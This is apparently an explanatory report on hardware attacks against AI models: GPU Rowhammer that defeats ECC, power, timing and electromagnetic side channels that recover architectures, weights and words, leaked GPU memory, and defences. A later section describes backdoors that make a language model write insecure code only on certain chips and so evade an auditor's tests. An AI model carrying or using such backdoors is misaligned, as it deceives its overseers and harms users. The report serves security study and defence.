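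Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected the flip counts below in *GPUThor*, their paper on a later attack. All are for an RTX A6000.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Demonstrated result | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | Off | Not relevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the GPU's memory and the computer | Off | On |
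| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all of main memory | Off | Off |

The figure for GDDRHammer works out to about 95 flips per bank, while Hu and colleagues themselves report an average of 129. They also tested 25 cards from two GPU generations and found that nearly every RTX A6000 was vulnerable, so the Toronto researchers' result wasn't peculiar to their card.

All four attacks needed error correction to be off. GPUs with GDDR6 normally come with it disabled, and GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards that way.

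### How error correction works, and when it fails

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits along with the data and treats only certain combinations of the two as valid. The type in these GPUs corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. This requires every valid combination to differ from every other in at least four bits.

Suppose 00000000 and 11110000 are both valid words, and the memory holds 00000000. When the chip reads an invalid word, it checks for a valid word one bit flip away.

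| Flips | Word read | Flips away from 00000000 | Flips away from 11110000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000000 | 1 | 3 | Correctly repaired to 00000000 |
| 2 | 11000000 | 2 | 2 | Error detected, but no way to choose a repair |
| 3 | 11100000 | 3 | 1 | "Repaired" to 11110000, which is wrong |

After three flips, error correction adds a fourth error, and the system records a successful repair. The program then continues with a wrong value, without warning.

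NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. This fits the known memory overhead of 6.25%, but eight check bits are too few to correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error in that much data. They can form 256 patterns, and a code that detects every double-bit error can use at most 128 of them to locate single-bit errors. Sixteen bytes and their check byte contain 136 bits, each of which needs its own pattern. Either NVIDIA's code misses some double-bit errors or it works differently from this description, and customers can't check which.

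In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. This was sound advice at the time because every flip that Lin and colleagues had found was alone in its row, and ECC repairs such flips.

### GPUThor

GPUThor, which the Toronto group disclosed in August 2026, defeats ECC by causing far more flips than earlier GPU attacks. Those attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the row next to the target. With GPUHammer's method, that row received about 17,000 activations per refresh period, barely more than the 12,300 to 15,800 that the weakest cells need to flip. GPUThor concentrates on that row and activates it about 110,000 times. The researchers first had to learn when a GPU merges repeated accesses into one and how often target row refresh intervenes. They found that it intervenes much less often than earlier studies had assumed.

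The researchers tested four NVIDIA Ampere cards with ECC off, attacking four memory banks on each card for a day per bank. A double or triple flip means two or three flipped bits within the same 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

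The total is 387 double and two triple flips. GPUThor reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on the less vulnerable A6000. When both attacks ran on the same cards, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. Its flip rate on the A5000 is close to the 550,000 flips per GB that researchers have achieved on DDR4.

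A simple calculation shows why the number of flips matters so much for ECC. If F flips land at random in C chunks of memory, the expected number of pairs in the same chunk is roughly

F² / (2C).

The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million chunks of 16 bytes. GPUHammer's method caused 658 flips there, which gives an expected 0.01 pairs of flips in the same chunk. GPUThor caused 94,389 flips, which gives about 266 expected pairs, close to the 306 the researchers counted. Double flips increase with the square of the number of flips, so ECC can look reliable until an attack improves and then fail hundreds of times.

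Most of these results come from tests with ECC off, so they show the bit flips ECC would have had to handle. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were rented cloud cards, and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on, so the researchers could test it only on their own A6000. There, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple bit flip that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value. They put the rate at about one detected error per hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gave one every two hours, based on an earlier result from a single memory bank.

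Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. One study of cloud machines found that recovery takes 18 minutes. At that rate, an attacker who causes an error after every hour of running time keeps the card out of service about 23% of the time. The card also replaces each failed row with a spare, but each memory bank has only eight spares. The A6000 ran out within 18 hours and marked itself as defective, which entitles its owner to a replacement, so a dishonest owner could cause errors deliberately to claim a new card.

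The researchers also gained full control of the computer with ECC on, in two ways. The first uses a detected double flip, after which the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it. The takeover takes less than one millisecond, but it works only if the IOMMU is off and the attacker already knows where the operating system keeps certain data. The second uses a triple flip and has neither limitation, so it succeeds even with the IOMMU on, and nothing stops the program.

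These takeovers were much harder than those without ECC. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in a usable position, as was the single triple flip. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable cells without crashing the card, and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. With ECC off, the whole process took 1.1 minutes on the same card, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method. ECC therefore still delays the attacker by days, during which the attack leaves many traces.

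The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that it worked on all four cards. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since it had nearly six times as many double flips, but nobody has shown this.

### Which GPUs are affected?

All the GPU bit flips in these studies occurred in GDDR6 memory, but not every card with GDDR6 is known to be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on several newer Ada-generation cards, such as the L4 and L40, and on two more Ampere products, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, but found no flips. They also found none on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, or the A30, which has HBM2.

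These negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The researchers checked only 1 GB on each card and used patterns they had developed for other cards. Memory chips may differ in their version of target row refresh, so a new pattern could succeed where these failed. Such conclusions can also change quickly. GPUHammer reported 8 flips in 2025, and a year later researchers produced tens of thousands on the same model of card. Researchers have also flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations by connecting the chips directly to test equipment.

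The Next Web also reports that the researchers found no flips in GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6. But the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those it tested, so whether GDDR7 is vulnerable is still unknown. GDDR7 and HBM3 can correct some errors inside the memory chip. This would hide single flips from an attacker, though researchers have defeated the same kind of protection in DDR5.

The most important uncertain case is the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM that many companies have used to train and run large models. According to The Next Web, BleepingComputer reported that GPUThor's takeover could still work on it. The paper argues only that the takeover should succeed if someone causes the right triple flip, because the A100's ECC can't handle one. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work. The researchers didn't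 test an A100, and the A30, which uses the same GPU design, showed no flips. The A100 is worth testing, but there is no evidence so far of a working attack on it.

### What operators can do

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to CyberInsider (2026), it tells operators to keep ECC on but not rely on it alone, to enable the IOMMU and check that it works, and to watch for memory errors, replaced memory rows and unexpected resets. NVIDIA also asks operators to reconsider which customers share a GPU. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, warned its members that a driver update doesn't fully solve the problem. It told them to start with shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any program.

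The researchers presented GPUThor at a security conference in The Hague in November 2026. The Next Web had reported that the attack code would be published on 15 November, but it is unclear whether that happened. Operators should assume that capable attackers can reproduce the method even without the code, because the paper describes it in detail.

ECC protects a model on a GDDR6 card better than any other available measure. It repairs single flips, including those that ruined the image classifiers, and turns most of the rest into visible crashes. On the A6000, there were 94 detected failures for one silent error. ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and slows AI models by up to 10%. An operator whose model barely fits on the card may be unwilling to give up 3 of its 48 GB. But the protection is worth the lost memory and speed for a model whose answers matter, and cloud providers should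 at least let customers switch it on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

Enabling the IOMMU has few drawbacks and blocks the direct route into main memory. This protects the computer but not the model, because an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can still read and alter every weight on the card. GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple flip also bypass the IOMMU by attacking the driver. NVIDIA could therefore improve this defence considerably by making the driver check the data it receives from the GPU.

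Giving each customer a whole GPU keeps other customers' programs away from the model. It doesn't protect against a malicious program the customer installs, such as a tampered software package, or against a customer who wants to take over the provider's machine. For those cases, the operator has to limit which programs may run on the GPU.

Monitoring is probably more useful than the advice suggests. On the A6000, there were about 1,000 flips for every double flip, and on the A5000 about 300. With ECC on, an attacker would therefore usually cause hundreds of corrected errors before the first one that ECC couldn't repair. An operator who stops a program after a sudden rise in corrected errors has a good chance of interrupting the attack. The alarm has to trigger early, though, because the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read that counter,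 which helps attackers see when they have flipped a bit. Replaced rows are a poorer signal, since a silent triple flip doesn't trigger a replacement.

A lasting solution requires different memory. Stronger codes can correct several flips at once, but they take up more space and bandwidth. Two other methods prevent flips. With refresh management, the hardware counts the activations in each bank and pauses access at a set limit so the chip can do extra refreshes. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, so an attacker can no longer use decoys to keep the chip from protecting the row under attack.

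Industry standards already include refresh management for GDDR6, DDR5 and HBM3, but manufacturers may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found CPUs with DDR5 don't use it. Lin and colleagues suggest that some GDDR6X chips do, which might explain why the RTX 4090 showed no flips. Nobody has measured how much either method would slow down a GPU, and owners can't add row counters to cards they already bought.

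## What does a chip reveal about the model it is running?

In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secret data from effects such as a chip's power use or timing. Unlike Rowhammer, the attack does not change what the chip stores. The target may be the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights, the user's inputs or the model's outputs. Some of these are much harder to recover than others. Researchers have recognised a model's architecture from temperature and power readings that any user of a GPU can request. Published attacks on GPUs have recovered at most about 10,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

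### Why computation leaks

A processor keeps the numbers it is using in small storage slots called registers. Changing a bit in a register moves a little charge, so overwriting 0000 with 1111 takes more current than overwriting it with 0001. The current produces heat and an electromagnetic field, which a probe near the chip can pick up. To predict these effects, attackers usually assume that they grow with the number of 1s in a value (its Hamming weight) or with the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new one (the Hamming distance). Both assumptions are crude, but Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, found that they worked on NVIDIA chips.

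A trace, which is a recording of the signal over time, also shows the order of operations. Large matrix multiplications fill long stretches, and simpler steps appear as short breaks. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded traces from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. They could see all 16 of the model's layers in sequence for a single token.

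An attacker can exploit some leaks without measuring equipment. Data in a cache arrives sooner than data from DRAM, so a co-tenant can time its own memory accesses and infer which memory the victim has been using. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes two common methods. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and the victim share some memory, such as a software library. The attacker removes a piece of it from the cache, waits, and loads it again. If it loads quickly, the victim has used it since it was removed. Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks which parts of that data the victim's program has pushed out.

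### Recognising the architecture

Cache Telepathy, an attack on models that run on a CPU, uses both methods to watch a library's matrix multiplication functions. The attacker infers the size of each matrix from the pattern of calls, and the structure of the layers from those sizes. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker finds a 64 × 576 matrix in a layer with 64 input channels. Each filter then has 576/64 = 9 weights per channel, so it must be 3 × 3. For the image classifier VGG-16, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16.

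Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this kind of inference, because the pattern of reads and writes still shows where each layer ends.

On a GPU, the attacker may not need to time anything, because NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool reports the card's power use and temperature to ordinary users. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both about seven times per second for two minutes while a model ran on an A40, a data-centre card. They made 100 such recordings of each model and trained a neural network on 80% of them.

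On the remaining recordings, which covered eight public language models, the network identified the running model's family correctly 89% of the time on average. Half of the eight belonged to Google's T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have scored 50%. Given the family, the network always identified which T5 model or which of two Meta models was running. Running other programs on the same GPU made little difference.

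The network can only choose among models it has already seen, so the attack identifies a model rather than reconstructing it. Seven readings per second are also far too few to reveal weights, because a GPU goes through more than a hundred million clock cycles between readings. For an open-weight model, though, identifying it may be all the attacker needs, because the weights are public.

### Guessing a weight

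Attackers recover weights with correlation analysis, a method researchers developed for stealing encryption keys. The attacker tries different values for a weight, predicts the leakage each would produce for many known inputs, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements.

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight of 3, 5 or 7, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the product when written in binary. For an input of 3, an attacker testing a weight of 5 would calculate a product of 15, which is 1111 in binary, and so predict a leakage of 4. Suppose the power measurements also include a constant background and some noise.

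| Input | Measured power | Prediction if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.99 | −0.51 | 0.63 |

The weight is evidently 3. On a real GPU, thousands of other operations add noise, and the correct guess may have a correlation close to zero. With n measurements, wrong guesses reach correlations of around 1/√n by chance. To stand out among tens of thousands of wrong guesses, the correct one needs a correlation r about five times as large, so the attacker needs roughly

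n = 25/r²

measurements. If r is 0.002, that is about 6 million.

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If the chip adds the products one by one, each running total depends only on the previous total and one new weight. The attacker can therefore find the first weight, calculate the total and move on to the next. For nine 8-bit weights, this takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, while guessing them all at once would mean searching 2^72 combinations. A mistake in an early weight makes the later totals wrong.

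An attacker can use the same traces to recover many weights, but each weight needs its own search, so the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model.

### How many weights have researchers recovered?

Two studies have applied this method to GPUs. *BarraCUDA* attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked one of the same boards and then tried to attack a gaming card from a distance.

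| Attack | Hardware and number format | Position of the sensor | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, FP16 | On the circuit board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, INT8 | On the circuit board | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| Kraken, near | Jetson Orin Nano, INT8 | At the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
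| Kraken, far | RTX 4090, BF16 | 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th for three single weights |

The attacker in BarraCUDA needs physical possession of the device with its heatsink removed, an identical board to practise on, and knowledge of the model's architecture and inputs. Recording the traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and the search then took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take 11 years of computing time, or about four days on a thousand machines. Llama 3 70B would take some 800,000 years, even if there were no other obstacles. The researchers didn't extract a complete model because they considered it beyond their own computing resources, though within those of a well-funded company or state.

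Weights are also harder to recover when a chip adds several products in one step. On the Orin Nano, one instruction adds four, so the attacker faces 2^32 combinations instead of 256. An attacker who controls the inputs can set three of the four to zero and recover one weight at a time. This is easy in the first layer but much harder in deeper ones, because their inputs come from earlier layers. BarraCUDA therefore stopped after the first layer on that board.

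Kraken gets more information from each trace than BarraCUDA does. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and within a group the same weight is multiplied by many different inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicted the leakage of a single thread and treated the rest as noise, whereas Kraken adds up the predictions for all the results that depend on the same weight. Kraken can also combine measurements from several moments when the chip uses that weight, and with three combined, it recovered one weight from just over 10,000 traces.

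Kraken compares its results with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed. This slightly overstates the improvement, because BarraCUDA already averaged 300,000 traces on the Orin Nano. Kraken's more important advance was to attack the GPU's Tensor Cores, the matrix multiplication units that language models mainly rely on. BarraCUDA had attacked only the GPU's general-purpose units.

The result at 100 cm falls far short of stealing a model. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They call the far-field attack "not yet practical". Without that assumption, an attacker on the RTX 4090 would have to guess eight 16-bit weights at once, which have 2^128 possible combinations. If the attacker could hold the other seven inputs constant, each weight would take about 2^44 (18 trillion) guesses, compared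 with about 35,000 in BarraCUDA. Holding those inputs constant is difficult in a language model because users choose words, not the numbers that enter the layer.

A fine-tuned model is an easier target. Many companies take an open-weight model and train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. An attacker can download the original model and needs to recover only the adapter. The common method LoRA stores the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, while two thin matrices of 2,048 by 8 have 32,768 together, or 128 times fewer. Kraken suggests that this makes an attack feasible for someone with enough computing power. That may be too optimistic for language models, given 18 trillion guesses per weight, but having fewer weights to recover does reduce the work in any attack where the work depends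 on their number.

Nobody has publicly recovered all the weights of a frontier model from a data-centre GPU through a side channel. BarraCUDA only discusses such chips. An attacker would have to locate the active multiprocessors and might need several probes to record them in parallel. A large model also runs on several GPUs at once. Breaking into the company's network is probably a much easier way to get the weights.

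### Recovering words instead of weights

A user's conversation contains much less data than a model, and even a few words of it can be useful to an attacker. Alhalawani and colleagues showed that the Raspberry Pi's electromagnetic signal reveals the words generated by a language model running on it. They held a probe against the underside of the board and recorded the signal during the last step for each token, when the model multiplies 2,048 internal numbers by a large matrix to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary.

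The researchers collected 2,415 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression", and trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the signals. The network identified the right word from a single new trace 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, it was still right 89% of the time. The attacker can do this preparation on their own device, which matters because a user's conversation happens only once and can't be recorded repeatedly for training.

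A network that can output only 50 words will misidentify every other word as one of those 50. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate the 2,048 internal numbers, and multiplied its estimate by the model's public matrix. For words in the training data, this picked the right token from the whole vocabulary 94.3% of the time. For 25 new words, the best version placed the right token among its top 100 in 67% of cases, but essentially never among its top five. An attacker might be able to use the surrounding text to pick the right word from the list, though the researchers didn't try this.

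The internal numbers also depend on the prompt, so the researchers trained a third model to reconstruct the prompt from them. Every prompt asked the target model to repeat "hello" and one secret word, and the third model recovered the secret word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Because the prompts were so simple, this is weak evidence that the attack would work on a long private message.

The other test conditions also made the attack easier. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and an electrical signal marked the start of the step the researchers wanted to record. A real attacker would have to find where that step starts in the trace and cope with changing speeds, though the researchers think both problems are solvable. They didn't test a GPU, where many more operations overlap.

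Researchers have recovered inputs from other chips as well. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used an FPGA accelerator's electromagnetic signal to identify the handwritten digits the chip was processing, with about 88% accuracy. Again, the attacker only had to choose among known categories.

### Data left in GPU memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes one of the most complete recoveries of a chat, which required no physical measurements. The attack exploited a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each of a GPU's processing units has a small, fast local memory. The affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left there.

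On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, this exposed about 5.5 MB at a time, or 181 MB for each query to a language model with 7 billion weights. The leaked pieces of weights were enough to identify an open-weight model. The attacker could then wait for the input to the model's last layer, which was only about 4 KB, and multiply it by the publicly available weights to get the next token. The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow.

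The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the model, and the large cloud providers rarely allow this kind of sharing. The researchers had also replaced one of the serving program's multiplication routines with a more conventional one to simplify the demonstration. NVIDIA and Arm said that their GPUs weren't affected.

The fix is for the GPU to clear its local memory after each computation, before anything else can run. One driver for AMD GPUs already cleared the memory, but as a separate task, so another program waiting in the queue could run first.

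AMD began releasing its own fix in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024) describes an operating mode that runs only one program on the GPU at a time and clears the GPU's registers between programs. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs share, but gives no figures. For some consumer cards, the company planned the update for October 2025, 21 months after the flaw became public.

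In February 2025, AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reported a similar problem in the GPU's main memory, which AMD's Linux drivers didn't clear sufficiently. A driver update fixed this. Clearing memory is an old and simple precaution, but it has to cover every kind of memory on the chip.

### Defences against side channels

Restricting access to the sensors is the easiest defence. Without power and temperature readings, a co-tenant can't carry out an attack like Energon. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable these readings for sensitive uses. Customers then lose readings they use to monitor their own work, but the provider could still warn them when a card gets too hot. The restriction doesn't stop an operator, who can read the sensors anyway, or someone with a probe.

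Constant-time computation removes timing leaks by performing the same operations in the same order whatever the data. The program runs more slowly because it cannot take shortcuts such as skipping multiplications by zero. Its power use and radiation still depend on the data, however. The step that Alhalawani and colleagues attacked already runs the same way for every token, which made the traces easier to compare.

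Added noise makes the correct guess harder to see. The number of traces needed grows with 1/r², so noise that reduces the correlation r to a tenth forces the attacker to collect a hundred times as many, but it does not stop an attacker who has enough time. The natural noise of a busy GPU gives only limited protection. When Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 inputs at once instead of one, the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. A metal shield would block reception at a distance, but an attacker who owns the device can remove it.

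Shuffling makes the chip perform the multiplications in a new random order each time. With nine multiplications, a given weight is used at the expected moment in only one trace out of nine, so its correlation falls to a ninth and the attacker needs 81 times as many traces. A known workaround is to add up the signal over all nine moments, which reduces this to about nine times as many. Kraken already does something similar, averaging the signal over three to five clock cycles because the GPU's scheduling varies slightly.

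Masking splits each secret value into random parts. To hide a weight of 3 in 8-bit arithmetic, the chip might pick 200 at random and store 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping around at 256. It multiplies each part by the input separately and combines the results later. It picks a new random number each time, so neither part alone correlates with the weight. An attacker can still combine the leakage of both parts. Such higher-order attacks have long worked against masked encryption, although they typically need many more traces.

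Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and steps that aren't simple sums, such as setting negative values to zero, require extra work. BarraCUDA, Kraken and the Raspberry Pi study all recommend masking or shuffling, but none measured how much either would slow down a model. BarraCUDA also suggests a trick that should barely slow the model down. Many layers add a constant, called the bias, at the end of the sum. If the chip starts with the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess it together with the first weight, which raises the number of combinations for FP16 from 2^16 to 2^32. The trick doesn't work for the INT8 models in the study, which store the bias in a different format.

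NVIDIA responded to BarraCUDA by advising users to prevent physical access. This advice is reasonable in a data centre, where locked rooms and security cameras keep most people away from the chips. It doesn't help a company that sells its model inside a camera or a car, because the buyer may be the attacker.

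## Does hardware make other attacks on models stronger or weaker?

Hardware flaws can make other attacks on AI easier. Many attacks need something that an outsider lacks, such as knowledge of the model's architecture or the ability to change its weights, and a hardware flaw can provide it. Hardware can also weaken attacks, for example when a chip detects or disrupts malicious inputs. So far, there is better evidence that hardware strengthens attacks than that it weakens them, though the gain is often smaller than the headline figures suggest.

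### How attackers combine hardware and software

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, apply this idea to compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases and other software. They distinguish algorithmic attacks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from attacks on software and hardware. Algorithmic attacks often assume that the attacker knows the architecture, while a hardware attack may reveal the architecture and little else, so the two can complement each other. Targeted bit flips similarly use a search to find the critical bit and Rowhammer to flip it.

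In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants to find out a model's architecture by timing shared caches. The measurements are noisy, and it is hard to tell where one layer ends and the next begins, so the attacker also plants a malicious package in the software that runs the model. At the start of each layer, the package triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause. The attacker's timing program detects these interrupts and uses them to divide its measurements by layer.

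A package that runs inside the victim's software would get cleaner data from the cache, but it could probably read the architecture and weights directly. The cache is useful mainly if the victim stops the package from sending data out. In another example, a prompt exploits a software bug to make the machine access memory so often that bits flip in the weights. However, a prompt would rarely give an attacker the precise control over memory accesses that Rowhammer needs. The paper only outlines these attacks, so it is a guide to what researchers should test.

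### Fooling a model through a substitute

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake, such as a stop sign that a car's camera reads as a speed limit sign. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which here shows how a change in each pixel would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

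altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient).

An attacker without the weights can send the victim model many inputs, train a substitute model on its outputs and use the substitute to calculate the changes to an image. Images that fool the substitute often fool the victim too. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes such an attack on a model in a hardware accelerator. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), partly because FGSM changes the whole image and so depends less on peculiarities of the substitute.

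An attack designed on an imperfect substitute can still work on the victim, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the victim's score is a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight of the same size but either positive or negative. If the substitute has the right sign for a share p of the weights, the attack keeps 2p − 1 of its full strength. At p = 0.6, that is only 20%. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, the weakened attack still has nearly 80 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size, because random changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are far more complicated, but related architectures tend to share weaknesses, so a leaked architecture should help the attacker.

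Researchers used DeepSniffer, an attack from 2020, to test how much information leaked by hardware helps an attacker fool a model. Its preprint, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), describes how they reconstructed the image classifier ResNet18 from its memory traffic with only small errors. They simulated the eavesdropping with NVIDIA's performance counters. Next, they built groups of four substitute models and used them to alter 1,000 images so that ResNet18 would choose a particular wrong category.

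| Architecture of the substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 14.6% |
| VGG | 18.1% |
| DenseNet | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Reconstructed from the leak | 75.9% |

The leak clearly helped, but the comparison omits an obvious baseline, an attacker who tries ResNet18 without a leak, which is possible because the architecture is public. The experiment therefore mostly measures the value of knowing which public architecture the victim uses.

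*NeuroUnlock* (2022) later reported more mixed results from using the same method against VGG-11, another classifier, whose owner had disguised its architecture with extra layers and branches. Altered images made on a public ResNet-34, which has a different architecture, succeeded 88% of the time, while those made on the researchers' imperfect reconstruction of the original architecture averaged 51.7%. Other public models did much worse than ResNet-34, at 48% for Inception-V3 and 14% for GoogleNet, so an attacker without a leak may have to try several.

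Substitutes built on the disguised architecture itself succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but they had learned almost nothing, and their accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The low success rate therefore overstates how well the disguise protects a model, since an attacker would notice the poor accuracy and switch to another architecture, such as ResNet-34. The disguise also made the models 37% slower on average.

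Chaudhuri and colleagues, who identified models from a GPU's power use and temperature, also attacked two of Google's image models using substitute models with the architecture these readings revealed. The attacks succeeded 83 to 99% of the time, but it is unclear how much the readings helped, because the researchers didn't test an attacker without them.

Stolen weights would help an attacker more than a stolen architecture, and approximate values would be enough. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who can measure a chip's power use without noise. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover an encryption key, but 5,000 to make a working copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 to copy VGG-11. For ResNet-18, 200,000 weren't enough. One reason is that each layer discards information, so the values deeper in the network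 vary less and reveal less about the weights. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million measurements, so for now power readings are a poor way to copy a model.

### Models that behave differently on different chips

Chips without flaws can also help an attacker, because different chips round numbers differently. In the FP16 format, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the chip rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. If the chip adds the two 1s first, however, the total is 2,050. The result therefore depends on the order of additions, and each GPU uses an order that suits its design.

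*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a sum that should have been exactly 1 but came to 0.99999994 on an A100 GPU and 0.99999905 on an H100. Compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip, cause further differences by merging steps. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a compiler simplifies ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points. In the researchers' first tests, the outputs differed by less than a millionth, and no prediction changed.

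An attacker who supplies the model can use these tiny differences to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, in this case running on a particular chip. Möller and colleagues picked an image and trained a classifier until its two leading categories were almost tied. They then reordered weights or flipped a few bits until one GPU chose one category and another GPU chose the other. This worked in at least 94% of attempts on average, except between two A100 set-ups that computed identical results for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Each backdoor affected only one image, and the method became unreliable with more than four images.

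In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed this limit and applied the idea to language models. They left the first eight layers unchanged and recorded how these layers' outputs differed between platforms. They then trained the next few layers to enlarge the difference until it identified the platform. Finally, they trained the remaining layers to make the model write insecure code when the difference indicated an A100 and safe code otherwise.

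On a set of difficult programming tasks, the resulting 8-billion-weight model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before the last training step. An auditor who tested the model on an H200 would see it write vulnerable code only occasionally. Its scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

Conditions in a real data centre may weaken this backdoor. The researchers ran one request at a time, but a busy server processes many together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. When Möller and colleagues varied the number of images processed together, some of their backdoors kept working and others failed almost completely. Nobody has shown how often the language-model version would work on a busy server.

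Software settings can also trigger a backdoor. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that activate only when the prompt contains a certain token and the server runs the model in a faster, optimised mode. The backdoors' average success rate ranged from 62 to 95%, depending on the type of optimisation. Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental cases in 100 popular models, and in 31 of them found inputs for which compiling changed the answer. They searched for inputs on which the model was almost undecided, so this is much weaker evidence of danger than the word "backdoor" suggests.

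Most of these backdoors are fragile. Loose and colleagues tested defences on a simpler version of their backdoor, which marks the model's answers with an invisible character. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights, or running the model with 32-bit numbers, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 1%. One step of extra training removed at least 94% of the backdoors in image models. But using 32-bit numbers doesn't rule out a backdoor, since Möller and colleagues also built working ones in that format. Switching to 32-bit numbers probably helps because the attacker hadn't prepared for it, and an attacker who expected the switch might adapt.

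The most practical precaution is to test a model with the same chip, software and settings that will be used to serve it. This should reveal a backdoor that affects many prompts, but it would probably miss one tied to a single image.

### Chips that look for malicious inputs

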